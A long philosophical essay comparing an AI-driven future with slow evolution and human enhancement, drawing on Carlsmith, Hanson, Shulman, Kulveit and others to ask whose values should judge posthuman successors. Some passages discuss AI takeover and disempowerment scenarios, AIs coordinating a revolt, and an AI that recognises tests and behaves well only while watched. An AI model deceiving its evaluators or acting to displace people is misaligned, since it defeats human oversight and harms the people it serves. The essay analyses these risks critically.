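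Carlsmith allows that something like friendship might survive because cooperation is often useful. Love usually involves more than useful cooperation. A man who looks after his wife when she has dementia gets little in return, and if he left her as soon as she stopped being useful, we would doubt that he had loved her. Carlsmith also points out that cooperation gives nobody a reason to be kind to the weak. Parental love may last wherever the young need long care, but agents who can make adult copies of themselves would have no use for it.

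Some people think that beauty is just good design, and give the gazelle as an example. Carlsmith replies that missiles aren't very beautiful, and that factories are only all right. Even if the universe were full of elegant machines, there might be nobody in it who found them elegant. Appreciating beauty could help a scientist notice a promising theory, but it is hard to see how stopping to look at a sunset would help anyone compete.

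Carlsmith's more hopeful view imagines a world of power maximisers as something like nature, with constantly changing strategies and a great variety of creatures, which would at least be more interesting than a galaxy of paperclips. People disagree about whether nature is good on balance, because it includes both wolves raising their cubs and parasites eating their hosts alive. The Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin went further and saw evolution as the world's progress towards God, with complexity, consciousness and love all increasing together. Carlsmith didn't like Teilhard's book, and the example of the first farmers suggests that one kind of progress can set back another.

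Another member of his audience asked whether such a world might contain valuable things that we haven't thought of. It might, but Carlsmith suggests that anything specific enough to be valuable probably won't arise by chance. He thinks unconstrained competition could plausibly be very bad, and that this is reason enough not to simply let it happen.

### Enjoying the universe later

The researcher Carl Shulman thinks that good values may put an expanding civilisation at almost no disadvantage. He imagines two civilisations that start colonising the universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as they can. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians can expand almost as fast as the Locusts by waiting until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can before using their resources to make people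 happy.

In the meantime, their probes have to carry instructions to do this later. The probes already need a vast amount of information for navigation and construction, so the extra instructions might add only a billionth to the data. Most of a probe's mass is fuel, shielding and machinery, so the effect on its speed would be smaller still, and Shulman suggests one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, far less than the difference a few unlucky collisions with dust could make.

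Even this tiny handicap would eventually decide the race in an infinite universe. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has to end after some billions of light years. Shulman says that if the two civilisations then divided the reachable universe equally and didn't waste it, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

The number of generations matters for the same reason. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations. In a model of long-range colonisation, there are only a few. A lineage that does 1 per cent better than another at each hop is about 10 per cent ahead after ten hops, but after 1,000 hops it outnumbers the other by about 21,000 to 1. A civilisation that could reach most of its targets in a few long jumps might therefore keep its original values,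 even if faster rivals had a slight advantage.

Hanson, commenting on Shulman's argument, agreed that patient colonists could keep a large share of the unburned resources, but said they would need a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman thinks these traits are easier to program into a probe than to find in a person. Computers can keep several copies of their instructions and correct errors, so harmful mutations could be far rarer than in living things.

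Error correction protects a probe from accidental changes, but it may not stop the members of a civilisation from reconsidering what they want and deciding to keep racing. Other commenters mentioned the resources needed to defend each star and the possibility that the probes would suffer. Shulman replied that probes would use most of their mass for things other than computation, so any suffering in them would probably be small compared with the happiness that came later.

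His argument also works only if acting on good values can be postponed. Someone who wants the universe to contain happy people can accept a few billion years of austerity first. But honesty and kindness can't be postponed, because a civilisation that lies to others and enslaves them until it has won can't go back and treat them well. Even postponing happiness works only if the Eudaimonians still want it after the long wait.

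## Is rapid AI-driven change different in kind from slow evolution?

Selection can reshape a family line as well as a population of machines, so fear of competition can't fully explain why people accept a future of strange descendants but dread one of strange machines. To look for another explanation, suppose three histories end with the same population of posthumans, who have the same minds, bodies, art and politics. In the first, natural evolution produces them over a million years. In the second, parents choose enhancements for their children, producing the posthumans after ten generations. In the third, AIs displace humans within ten years and then rebuild themselves as the same posthumans.

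| Route | Time | Human generations | Share of the change that fits into an 80-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution | 1 million years | 40,000 | 0.008% |
| Chosen enhancement | 250 years | 10 | 32% |
| AI displacement | 10 years | Less than one | All of it |

Nobody could tell from the final population alone which history had produced it. If one history is worse, it must be because of what happened along the way, such as whether anyone killed, robbed or ignored the people living at the time.

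Someone who cares only about the amount of harm can't assume that slow evolution is the least harmful route to a posthuman future. Natural selection works partly through early death, and for most of the past perhaps half of all children died before they grew up. If that continued for 40,000 generations with only a million births in each, 20 billion children would die, more than twice the number of people now alive. Nobody would have wronged these children, but their deaths would still add to the total harm.

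The three routes might lead to different outcomes. In a conversation that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson says that if selection is simple and strong enough to have a single best outcome, it will reach that outcome wherever it starts. In that case, anyone who dreads what AIs would eventually become should also dread what our biological descendants would become. But Hanson thinks the world is complex enough for several outcomes to be stable, so starting points have lasting effects, as they have had on where cities are and which languages people speak. He relies on this when he says that our heritage can survive. It also means that starting with machines instead of humans could make a permanent difference, unless the first machines are already much like us.

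### The charge of "othering"

Hanson says that people who fear AIs but not their own great-grandchildren are "othering" the AIs, or treating them as a hostile tribe. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs the charge. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill us, overthrow governments and take our property, and more likely to have goals that would leave the future nearly worthless. Hanson denies both claims. If he is right, the extra fear is only an arbitrary preference for our own group.

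Carlsmith takes the charge seriously, but he points out that some differences are good reasons for fear. If Bob differs from you because he likes to murder people, you have good reason to keep your children away from him. Every moral view also has to draw lines somewhere, or it couldn't explain why you may own a laptop but not a slave. The charge therefore holds only if AIs would be no more dangerous or alien than our descendants.

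Hanson expects AIs to be more like us than critics fear, because their makers will fit them to human roles and the law will restrain them. He also expects future humans to differ from us more than critics hope.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't argue enough for his claim about AIs. Training an AI for a human role doesn't ensure it will have human values, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson just assumes that laws would still protect us once AIs had most of the hard power. He takes the claim about future humans more seriously, though he suspects Hanson exaggerates how much our ancestors would disapprove of us.

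In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson says his critics must believe that AIs would evolve beyond anything we could value, but that our descendants, without AI, would not. Several differences between the two might justify this asymmetry.

### Descent and substrate

The three histories end with the same population, so what the successors are made of can't make one better than another. Few of the people Hanson criticises care about this in general. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky and others who fear AI don't object to minds made of silicon.

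Descent is harder to dismiss. In a conversation with Hanson, Mowshowitz defended favouring biological humans because he expects the biological difference to come with other differences he cares about. He said he would be very upset if his grandchildren differed from him as much as he expects AIs to. On this view, human ancestry is useful evidence about what someone will be like, much as a diploma is evidence of a surgeon's skill. But if we could examine an AI's motives directly and found them kind, we would learn little more from its ancestry. People who think descent matters in itself need a different argument, such as loyalty to humanity.

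Aaronson suggested that we accept change when we can see continuity. He has little in common with his two-year-old self, but he identifies with that child through all the versions in between. Hanson replied that AI will be continuous too, since each new version won't differ much from the last.

Aaronson worried about whether AIs are continuous with us, and this reply shows only that they are continuous with one another. A novelist whose books train a language model doesn't grow into that model the way a toddler grows into a physicist. A gradual merger of humans and machines would come closer to what Aaronson had in mind.

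### How much change fits into a lifetime

Speed is the most obvious difference, and Hanson has tried to measure it. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the number of our ancestors grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million during 2 million years of hunting and gathering. That is roughly one doubling every quarter of a million years. Farming economies doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. The table shows how much growth an 80-year life would contain at each of these rates, and at one doubling a year, a rate Hanson thinks we could adapt to.

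| Doubling time | Doublings in 80 years | Growth over 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 years (foragers) | 0.0003 | 0.02% |
| 1,000 years (farmers) | 0.08 | 6% |
| 15 years (industry) | About 5 | 40-fold |
| 1 year (a possible AI economy) | 80 | More than a million billion billion-fold |

The early figures are rough. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, had to rely on estimates of prehistoric population, and a participant in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* says "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics may add little to ordinary debate. The recent figure may also be too fast. Open Philanthropy puts world output in 2019 at $74 trillion, double its level 19 years earlier. At that rate, output would double about four times in a lifetime, growing 18-fold. But these corrections are small compared with the difference in growth between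 a farmer's lifetime and ours.

An economy that doubled every year couldn't do so for a whole lifetime. If its energy use grew at the same rate, it would need the Sun's entire output after about 44 years. It might still grow that fast for a decade or two. Hanson says the shifts to farming and industry each made growth 60 to 250 times as fast. A similar shift from today's rate would make the economy double every three weeks to three months, so doubling every year is slow by comparison.

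None of this shows how fast values would change. Hanson thinks cultural change has roughly kept pace with economic growth, but there are large exceptions. In 303, the Roman emperor Diocletian began a persecution of Christians, and in 380 one of his successors made Christianity the official religion. Someone could have lived through both, and by Hanson's figures the economy would have grown by about 6 per cent in that lifetime. Hanson also says growth was more disruptive a century ago, when people were moving to cities and seeing their first cars, than it is now, when most change happens in the background. An economy could double by adding data centres while people's views on marriage stayed the same.

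Slow change doesn't protect values in the long run either. Aaronson said that people might accept a change of 1 per cent in each generation, even if it eventually led to a very different world. If each generation keeps 99 per cent of what the previous one valued, half of the original values remain after 69 generations, or about 1,700 years. Only 1 per cent remain after about 11,500 years, and essentially none after a million.

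Slow change gives people time to notice mistakes and respond to them. Aaronson's main complaint about an abrupt takeover was that we would have much less chance to influence whatever replaced us. Hanson was confident that change wouldn't happen faster than we could adapt, but when Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said he meant whoever dominated the economy. By that definition, "we" could adapt even if AIs dominated the economy and every human was left behind.

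### Living alongside the successors

Speed also matters because rapid change makes very different beings live at the same time. In the million-year history, everyone lives among people much like themselves, and by the time the posthumans arrive, no humans are left for them to rob. In the ten-year history, the people who owned the Earth at the start are still using it when far more capable beings want it. Enhancement over ten generations falls in between. A woman might live to see grandchildren who think much faster than she does, but she would also have helped to raise them.

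Natural evolution has sometimes brought such different beings into contact. One of Aaronson's examples of an alarming takeover is our species' encounter with earlier humans. Our ancestors interbred with them a little but mostly wiped them out. People who find evolution peaceful are probably imagining a single lineage with no rivals.

Hanson doubts that AIs would treat us that way. He writes in IEEE Spectrum that short people don't conspire to murder tall people, and right-handed people don't exterminate left-handed ones, because they trade with, befriend and marry one another. Wars usually happen between separate nations and ethnic groups, so he thinks robots well integrated into our economy would be unlikely to kill us. A reader of Carlsmith's essay adds that clever people could defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they don't think of themselves as a side. AIs planning a revolt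 would have to recruit other AIs, any of which might expose the plot. Another reader objects that this assumes most of the AIs are already well-behaved.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that fear of punishment and disapproval restrains people more than kindness does. Working adults could kill all the retired people and take their savings. He suggests they don't, partly because doing so would make the next such attack easier, and they might be its victims. But workers also want retired people to be safe because they expect to grow old themselves, whereas no AI expects to become human. AIs would have a similar reason to protect us only if they thought that robbing humans would lead to AIs being robbed.

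Hanson also thought there was plenty of time. He wrote in Quillette in August 2023 that AIs were at least decades from replacing humans at most job tasks, and that they would have to change suddenly and radically to try to kill us, since companies tested AI agents often and in detail. The first claim looks less certain now, because AI systems have since learned to complete much longer tasks, especially in software, though he could still be right about most jobs. The second depends on how much the tests reveal. Hanson admits that AIs might act strangely in unusual situations and deceive people when they can get away with it. He answers that humans do the same, which is why we test for deception and watch people more closely when their circumstances change. But an AI that can recognize a test might behave well only while being tested.

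AIs could also leave people poor without using force. Hanson divides the world into AIs, people who own AIs or what AIs need, and everyone else. If AIs suddenly took most jobs, nearly everyone in the last group would lose their livelihood, and he says most humans might starve without enough charity. He recommends insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of assets if this happened. Such insurance could keep people fed and housed, but it wouldn't restore their influence.

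### Losing influence without an attack

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Tkeshelashvili et al., 2026) summarises Adam Bales's account of three ways AIs could disempower people. Only domination, in which AIs actively use power over us, resembles an invasion. AIs could also incapacitate us by making it harder for us to get what we want, or disenfranchise us by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future.

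Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how the others could happen without any AI plotting against us or suddenly becoming much more capable. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because we vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without us. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. A woman can buy coffee because someone needs her work and pays her for it. Even dictators need soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

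If AIs do the same work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human staff will lose to those that don't, and governments will face similar pressure from rival states. As people become less necessary, those in charge have less reason to please them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil money instead of taxes, and so can more easily ignore their citizens. Taxing AI companies to give everyone an income might worsen the problem, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them.

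People could end up richer than they are today while their share of economic and political power shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They compare it to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists can use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional work and reach larger audiences, but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AIs bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities, even though the economy is booming.

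Culture could change in a similar way. Beliefs that destroyed their followers used to die out with them, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. If AIs can spread ideas among themselves, that limit disappears. AIs could also invent and test ideas much faster than people do, leaving societies less time to develop what Kulveit and colleagues call "antibodies" against harmful ones. Values could then change rapidly for reasons unrelated to economic growth.

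This case is a useful comparison with slow evolution because it removes the easiest objections to AI. Nobody attacks anyone, property rights may survive, and each step may be legal and even popular. Hanson says many critics would still find it unacceptable for AIs to run our civilisation, even if the AIs had earned that position under the rules that now decide which humans run things. He seems to consider this inconsistent.

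There are two reasons to think it isn't. Under today's rules, someone who loses an election or a business can try again, and her children may do better. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a similar test to distinguish permanent disempowerment from ordinary delegation. People constantly let others decide for them, but they can still change the objectives and rules or take the authority back. Disempowerment becomes permanent when people have no realistic way to recover the influence they have lost.

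The other reason is that slow evolution never takes away people's influence over their own society. Each generation has been able to shape its own laws, work and customs, at least collectively. People living through gradual disempowerment would lose this influence to AIs within their own lifetimes. They wouldn't lose control over what humans will be like in a million years, because no generation has ever had it.

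Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would go so smoothly. He objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes the feedback by which each loss of influence leads to the next, but omits the feedback that might stop it. He expects people who thought they were losing control to organise and resist, causing major social conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives. This makes an unopposed decline less likely. It also suggests that disempowerment might not be peaceful, which would bring back the concern about violence.

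*How to Count AIs* (2026) answers that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is a safeguard while governments need voters' cooperation. But in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, elections continue while politicians rely on AIs to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. The right to vote would help only if officials could still carry out what voters had chosen.

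### Consent and taking part

Nobody directs natural evolution, so although people never consented to it, nobody is ignoring a refusal. Companies that build AIs could ask for consent from the people those AIs might displace, since those people are alive now. Enhancement could have the consent of parents but not of their children.

Hanson replies that if people in the past had seen where change was heading and been allowed to vote, they might have voted against it, and we wouldn't be here. He is probably right, so requiring consent could prevent futures whose inhabitants would be glad to exist. But people may still have a right to refuse, just as a man may decline to sell his house even if the buyer's children would have loved living there.

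It may be more reasonable to demand that people take part in the change than that they all consent to it. English speakers, for example, made the modern language together over many generations without voting on it. Aaronson thinks a world in which people and AIs develop together, each constantly influencing the other, could be good by our descendants' standards, even if we would find it extremely strange. If AIs displaced people within ten years, there would be little time for this mutual influence.

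People could also appear to take part while contributing very little. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that humans will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AIs. If these teams are more efficient but express values that their human members wouldn't have expressed alone, important work could drift away from human values even if people still hold every job. For example, a newspaper columnist might let an assistant draft every opinion and still publish the columns under her own name.

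### Biology as an anchor

A voluntary, peaceful and gradual handover could still lead somewhere terrible. In Lantz's paraphrase, Grace suggests that AIs could have any values, while humans perhaps couldn't, because we are "grounded by being particular biological creatures". Hanson answers that the main lesson of anthropology is how varied human values can be. He says ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that farming replaced foragers' values with respect for hierarchy and obedience. In his view, people in rich societies have now partly gone back, behaving like farmers at work and foragers at home.

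Anthropology supports Hanson's claim that human values vary widely, but all the cultures it studies consist of people with human brains. These people disagree about whom to marry and which gods to worship, yet nearly all of them feel fear and grief and grow fond of their children. This variety shows how much values can change while the brain stays roughly the same, but it provides little evidence about minds without such a brain. Mowshowitz told Hanson that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy that had the values of China in 2000 BC, although they aren't his own. He thought he could accept most past human civilisations because of how biological humans work.

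This anchor holds only while our biology stays much the same. A million years of evolution could greatly change the brain, and ten generations of enhancement might remove jealousy, grief or the need for company. Hanson sees no obvious limit on how strange even a world of only brain emulations could become. Grace's suggestion is therefore a good reason to trust our grandchildren's values more than an AI's, but it gives little support for trusting those of our descendants in a million years.

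The range of values AIs could have may also be narrower than Grace implies. Aaronson points out that we only need to worry about the values of the AIs we are likely to build, not those of every possible mind. Hanson says that companies and customers roughly choose these AIs' values. In *Linkpost What are reasonable AI fears by Robin Hanson 2023*, one reader replies that current technology doesn't let them do so even roughly, while another points out that GPT-4 behaved much better after its makers trained it with human feedback. That improvement shows that its makers could choose the model's usual behaviour, but not that they had chosen the values it would act on in unfamiliar circumstances or with much more power.

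Customers might not choose the traits we most want AIs to inherit. Grace especially wanted AIs to have experiences, and Hanson guessed that people would pay at least 5 per cent more for conscious cooks and chauffeurs. Grace thought they might prefer unconscious ones. That seems plausible, since many people would feel more comfortable giving orders to a cook who couldn't get bored or resentful. Commerce could then remove consciousness from most of the minds in the economy within a few years, whereas evolution has kept humans conscious so far.

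Lantz suggests that people who fear AI may worry less about civilisation drifting into a very different future than about it getting stuck along the way in a state it cannot leave. Slow evolution can also reach such states, but it usually takes many generations and leaves other lineages that might avoid them. If everyone relied on copies of a few AI systems, one mistake could spread everywhere before anyone had lived with it long enough to recognise it.

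## Whose values should decide?

Whether a change in values is a mistake depends on the standard we judge it by. We could use the values we have now, the values we would have after learning the facts and thinking carefully, the successors' own values, or a moral truth that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) makes similar distinctions for people deciding whether to enhance themselves radically.

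### One civilisation, four verdicts

Suppose that a million years from now our successors live around thousands of stars. They are conscious, healthy, brilliant and content. They keep their agreements and never go to war. But nobody has a friend, and nobody has written a song for half a million years. They know about friendship and art from old records but don't miss them, just as we don't miss reading the future in the livers of sheep.

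By our present values, posthumans whom competition had left without friends would have lost a great deal, though their world would be far better than an empty one. Blackford thinks we may have no alternative to choosing by those values, but adds that they include some openness to change. A woman who trains as a doctor expects the training to alter what she cares about, and usually welcomes this. But someone can be open to new tastes and priorities without being open to a life with no friends.

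On reflection, we might change our minds in either direction. We might discover that the posthumans' cooperation includes everything we like about friendship, without the jealousy, or that none of them would care if another disappeared. Different people might also reach different conclusions, in which case there would be no single verdict that "we" would give.

The successors would find nothing wrong with their future by their own values, but those values may be a poor test because contentment may be easy to produce. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) points out that future people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. A civilisation that had deleted the wish for friendship would then be as acceptable to its members as one that had found something better than friendship.

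If a moral truth should decide, the answer depends on what that truth is. Moorhouse and MacAskill list three main accounts of what makes a life go well. If only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, the successors have lost nothing as long as they feel as good as people with friends do. If only getting what you want matters, they have also lost nothing. But if friendship and the appreciation of beauty are good for people in themselves, the successors' lives lack two important goods, however content they are. Today these accounts mostly support the same choices, because health and education improve people's lives on all three, but they would support different ones in a civilisation that could design new kinds of mind.

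### The argument from the Greeks

Hardly anyone today wishes that the ancient Greeks had made their values permanent, since most of them accepted slavery. Hanson infers that we shouldn't try to lock in our descendants' values either. Blackford adds examples of welcome changes that our ancestors might have prevented if they had foreseen them, such as the loss of many sexual taboos and of many old reasons for going to war.

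In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith replies that our gladness proves very little, because almost any creature is glad that the process that made it didn't make creatures with different values instead. If we accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, we would have made a terrible mistake, but they would be glad we hadn't interfered, because interference would have meant less suffering.

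He thinks a better test is whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't made our values more Greek. Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature. If we could explain to him why this was wrong, and he came to agree, then preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. Aristotle might well have been persuadable, because he thought natural slaves couldn't deliberate for themselves, and about four centuries later Epictetus, who was born a slave, became one of the most admired philosophers in the Roman Empire.

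The table shows why the inhabitants' approval is such a weak test.

| World being judged | By the earlier people's values at the time | By the earlier people's values on reflection | By the inhabitants' own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ours, judged by Aristotle | Bad, because slavery is illegal | Perhaps good | Mostly good |
| The friendless civilisation, judged by us | Bad | Unclear | Good |
| The suffering-maximisers' world, judged by us | Terrible | Terrible | Good |

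Hanson can't easily adopt Carlsmith's test, because he denies that reason has had much to do with how values change. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson says argument is a relatively weak force and people mostly go along with the world as it changes. He also seems to think the Greeks would have been horrified by our values even on reflection. Carlsmith points out that if we are like the Greeks in this respect, we should expect our descendants' values to horrify us even after we fully understood them. That sounds like a reason to try to influence those values rather than welcome whatever comes.

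Hanson could avoid this conclusion by allowing that the Greeks might have come to approve of the changes. People can approve of a change that no argument caused. Washing machines and office jobs may have done more than philosophers to bring married women into paid work, but a thoughtful Greek might still decide that the result was fair. But if such approval was only a lucky by-product of past changes, we can't count on it for future ones.

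Carlsmith is uneasy about controlling future values too. He says we could influence them without fixing today's values in detail, by leaving room for changes we would endorse on reflection. He also argues that creating one being instead of another doesn't brainwash the one who never exists. But he admits that training an AI today isn't like creating a mind from scratch, so the worry about brainwashing is more serious there.

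Zvi Mowshowitz thinks we would pass the Greek test. As Lantz paraphrases him, an average ancient Greek or Egyptian would be shocked at first, but would come to see a lot of good in our world and, on reflection, endorse most of our values as well as our medicine. Hanson answered with a list of changes the ancients might hate. We no longer worship their gods or respect family lineages. We talk back to authority, care more about romance than about devotion to family, and destroy nature on a huge scale.

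Mowshowitz replied that most of the old norms had kept societies prosperous and orderly. He argued that people worshipped Apollo for practical reasons and would be fine with stopping if those reasons disappeared. That is plausible for a farmer who made sacrifices to keep the plague away, but less so for a man who tended his father's grave and wanted nothing in return. Hanson similarly objected that most people don't think of their attitudes to family, war or death as means to something else.

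Scott Aaronson suggested, again in Lantz's paraphrase, that Plato would come to find our world ordinary if he spent a decade in it. But he could get used to our world without approving of it. Ten years in the friendless civilisation might likewise stop us missing our friends. A change of mind counts as reflection only if it comes from understanding something better, and habit alone doesn't provide that understanding.

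### Where to stop on the ladder

People who want to preserve their values still have to say what those values are, and they can do so at different levels of abstraction. In Lantz's paraphrase of Hanson's conversation with Katja Grace, someone who values the song in Hanson's example could describe what they value as that song, as hip hop, as music, or as anything complex, difficult and enjoyable. Hanson is bothered that he can find no principle for choosing among these levels.

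He says part of the difficulty is that we infer people's values from their choices, so we learn most about how they value options close to those they have faced. Someone who buys a jazz record instead of a rock record reveals something about her taste in music. But nobody has had to choose between a galaxy with music and one with some other art that we couldn't hear.

Whether the friendless civilisation has lost something valuable depends on how broadly we define what we value. Its members have lost it if we value friendship specifically, but not if we value any lasting relationship that benefits both sides, because their contracts are relationships of that kind.

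An example from Grace suggests a partial answer. She enjoys broccoli and wouldn't mind coming to enjoy different foods instead, but she wouldn't want to stop enjoying what she eats. More generally, we can ask why we value something, and accept a substitute only if the same reason applies to it. A woman who loves a song for its melody might be just as happy with another song, but if she loves it because her mother used to sing it, no other song will do. Someone who values friendship only because friends are useful could accept contracts instead. Most of us also want to care about a friend for her own sake and to have her care about us, and a contract provides neither, so most of us shouldn't accept contracts as a substitute for friendship.

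This method won't settle every case, because people often don't know why they value something. But it helps them avoid defining what they value so narrowly that the end of any musical style counts as a disaster, or so broadly that almost anything may qualify. For example, a definition that requires only complexity, difficulty and enjoyment would include tax law, since some accountants enjoy it.

### If there is a moral truth

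*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* defines moral realism as the view that there are objective moral facts, which don't depend on human attitudes or practices. Anti-realists deny that there are such facts.

If realism is true, the friendless civilisation could be wrong about friendship, as Aristotle was about slavery. But we could be the ones who are wrong, since its members have had a million more years to think. How much weight their opinion deserves depends on how they reached it. If they gave up friendship after long and open debate, we should take their view seriously. But if friendship disappeared because people who worked every evening outcompeted people who had friends, their indifference shows only what helped their ancestors compete.

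Over the centuries, values around the world seem to have become more liberal. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the best explanation is that people have been discovering moral truths by intuition. *Explaining historical moral convergence* (Hopster 2019) argues that anti-realism explains the evidence better. If Huemer is right, we have some reason to expect our descendants to know more about morality than we do. But if liberal values spread because liberal societies outcompeted others, as Beren Millidge argues, the trend gives us no reason to expect this.

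Lantz notes that nobody in Hanson's conversations argued that moral improvement might be a deep principle of history. He asks whether you would rather travel to a random year in the past or to a hundred years after it. Most of us would probably choose the later year, and he suggests that better problem-solving may help people find more arrangements that benefit everyone. But the thought experiment is weak evidence of moral progress, because later centuries usually have better medicine and values closer to ours. Someone with different values, such as a devout medieval monk, might choose the earlier year.

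If anti-realism is true, there is no moral fact that the friendless civilisation has missed. But it doesn't follow that all futures are equally good, or that we must defer to whoever comes next. An anti-realist who hates suffering still has good reason to prevent a world of suffering-maximisers, even though she thinks nothing beyond people's attitudes makes her right.

Blackford, who doubts that any values have objective authority, uses this point against the writer Ted Chu. Chu thinks humanity's purpose is to create non-biological "cosmic beings" that will carry evolution forward, and that human happiness matters only as a means to that. Blackford asks why people should adopt this goal if it doesn't serve values they already have. He argues that even if evolution had a direction, we would have no obligation to help it along. People inspired by Chu's vision may still pursue it, but they can't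 tell everyone else that the universe requires it.

Whether people would agree after enough reflection is a separate question from whether moral realism is true. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* points out that a realist and an anti-realist could both expect all humans to reach the same ideals, and disagree only about whether those ideals are really true. They could also both expect permanent disagreement. So an anti-realist may have a clear standard if reflection leads everyone to the same ideals, and a realist may never be able to find the standard she believes exists. But Carlsmith says that on any form of realism in which reflection would reveal the truth to us, a future that would horrify us on reflection really is horrifying.

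### Minds we can't imagine

The friendless civilisation is fairly easy to judge because we know what its members lack. Real posthumans might be much stranger. The philosopher David Roden (2011) argues that they might have thoughts and sensations that don't belong to anyone. Theories such as Kantian ethics and liberalism are based on respect for persons and their choices, so it is hard to see how they could apply where there are no persons.

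Roden says this leads to a paradox. Our ethical theories can't account for posthuman values, which lie beyond their scope. But we can't use those theories to justify ignoring posthumans either, since our technology might create them. In *Posthuman Life*, he argues that we can't anticipate how posthumans will assess the world because we aren't posthuman. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks neither reasoning nor evidence limits how weird their experience could be.

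Holm (2016) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Evaluating the Posthuman Future*, a lecture published in *European Review*. Holm examines the problems we face in deciding whether a posthuman future would be good, and concludes that doing so is close to impossible.

These arguments are strongest for the most alien minds. Roden himself considers an objection based on the work of Donald Davidson, who doubted that we can make sense of a radically alien way of thinking. If we couldn't translate anything a creature seemed to say, we might have no reason to think it was speaking at all. And many possible posthumans wouldn't be so alien. If a being could feel agony, we would know something important about its life even if we understood nothing else about it.

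Not knowing what posthumans would be like is also no more a reason to welcome them than to reject them. Roden thinks we have an interest in making or becoming posthumans to find out what they are like, because they could result from what we are already doing. But nobody should run an experiment on everyone without knowing whether it is safe, and if this one is irreversible, we may learn the answer too late to use it.

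Blackford recommends starting with moderate enhancements, with a chance to assess the results after each. He borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure. A medical student aspires to a life she has seen other doctors lead. The first radically enhanced person would be more like a young traveller who leaves home to "find herself", but she would be going where nobody had been before. Small steps would let each group learn from the one before, though they wouldn't guarantee that we approved of the outcome.

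### A small target

Even a future we would gladly live in might fall far short of what was possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill score futures by comparing them with gambles. Extinction scores 0, and the best future we could realistically achieve scores 1. A future scores less than a half if a coin toss between that best future and extinction would be better. They call a future "mostly great" if it scores more than a half.

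Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives and are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. There is no war and very little suffering, and Earth is a natural paradise. They argue that even this world could lose most of its possible value through a flaw that its inhabitants don't notice. Its inhabitants might mistreat digital minds that they regard as mere software, or prize achievement when only bliss matters. The world may also be far too small. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

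One model resembles Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. In it, a future gets a random score between 0 and 1 on each of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and its value is the product of the five scores. The average score on each factor is 0.5, but the average value is only about 0.03. The best future in a thousand has a value of about 0.48, and only about one in 65 is worth at least half that much.

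The result depends on multiplying the scores for the five factors and on the factors being independent. If a wise civilisation tended to do well on all of them, very good futures would be much more common. The model also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to bring about a near-best future. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says that people would have to try very hard to work out what is morally best, even if it seemed strange at first, and then to bring it about.

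People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Moorhouse and MacAskill's companion essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) treats this as weak evidence that they will agree about much more in future. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can want both without sharing any ultimate goal. An abstract of the essay adds that agreement is doubtful whether or not there is a moral truth. If there is one, it may be too alien to motivate anyone. If there isn't, people who start from different places probably won't end up with the same very specific values.

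However, a low score needn't mean a bleak future. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* argues that our own world, with all the harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could, yet would hardly be barren. The friendless civilisation might also score very low and still be full of lives worth living. We could reasonably both regret what it had lost and be glad that it existed.

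### When the standards disagree

We can use different standards for different questions. Almost any successors would approve of themselves, so we can't use their values to choose which successors to create. But once they exist, their values matter a great deal to how we should treat them. We may have good reason to avoid creating the friendless civilisation, but if we met its members, we would have no right to force them to make friends.

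When our present values conflict with the values we would have on reflection, it seems better to follow the reflective ones, because they correct mistakes we would want to correct. But this reasoning is open to abuse, since anyone can claim that their opponents would agree with them after thinking harder. A government that banned music because its citizens would "really" prefer silence would be using this argument to ignore them. We can at least ask people what they value now, and anyone who wants to overrule their answer should be able to name the fact or argument that would change their minds.

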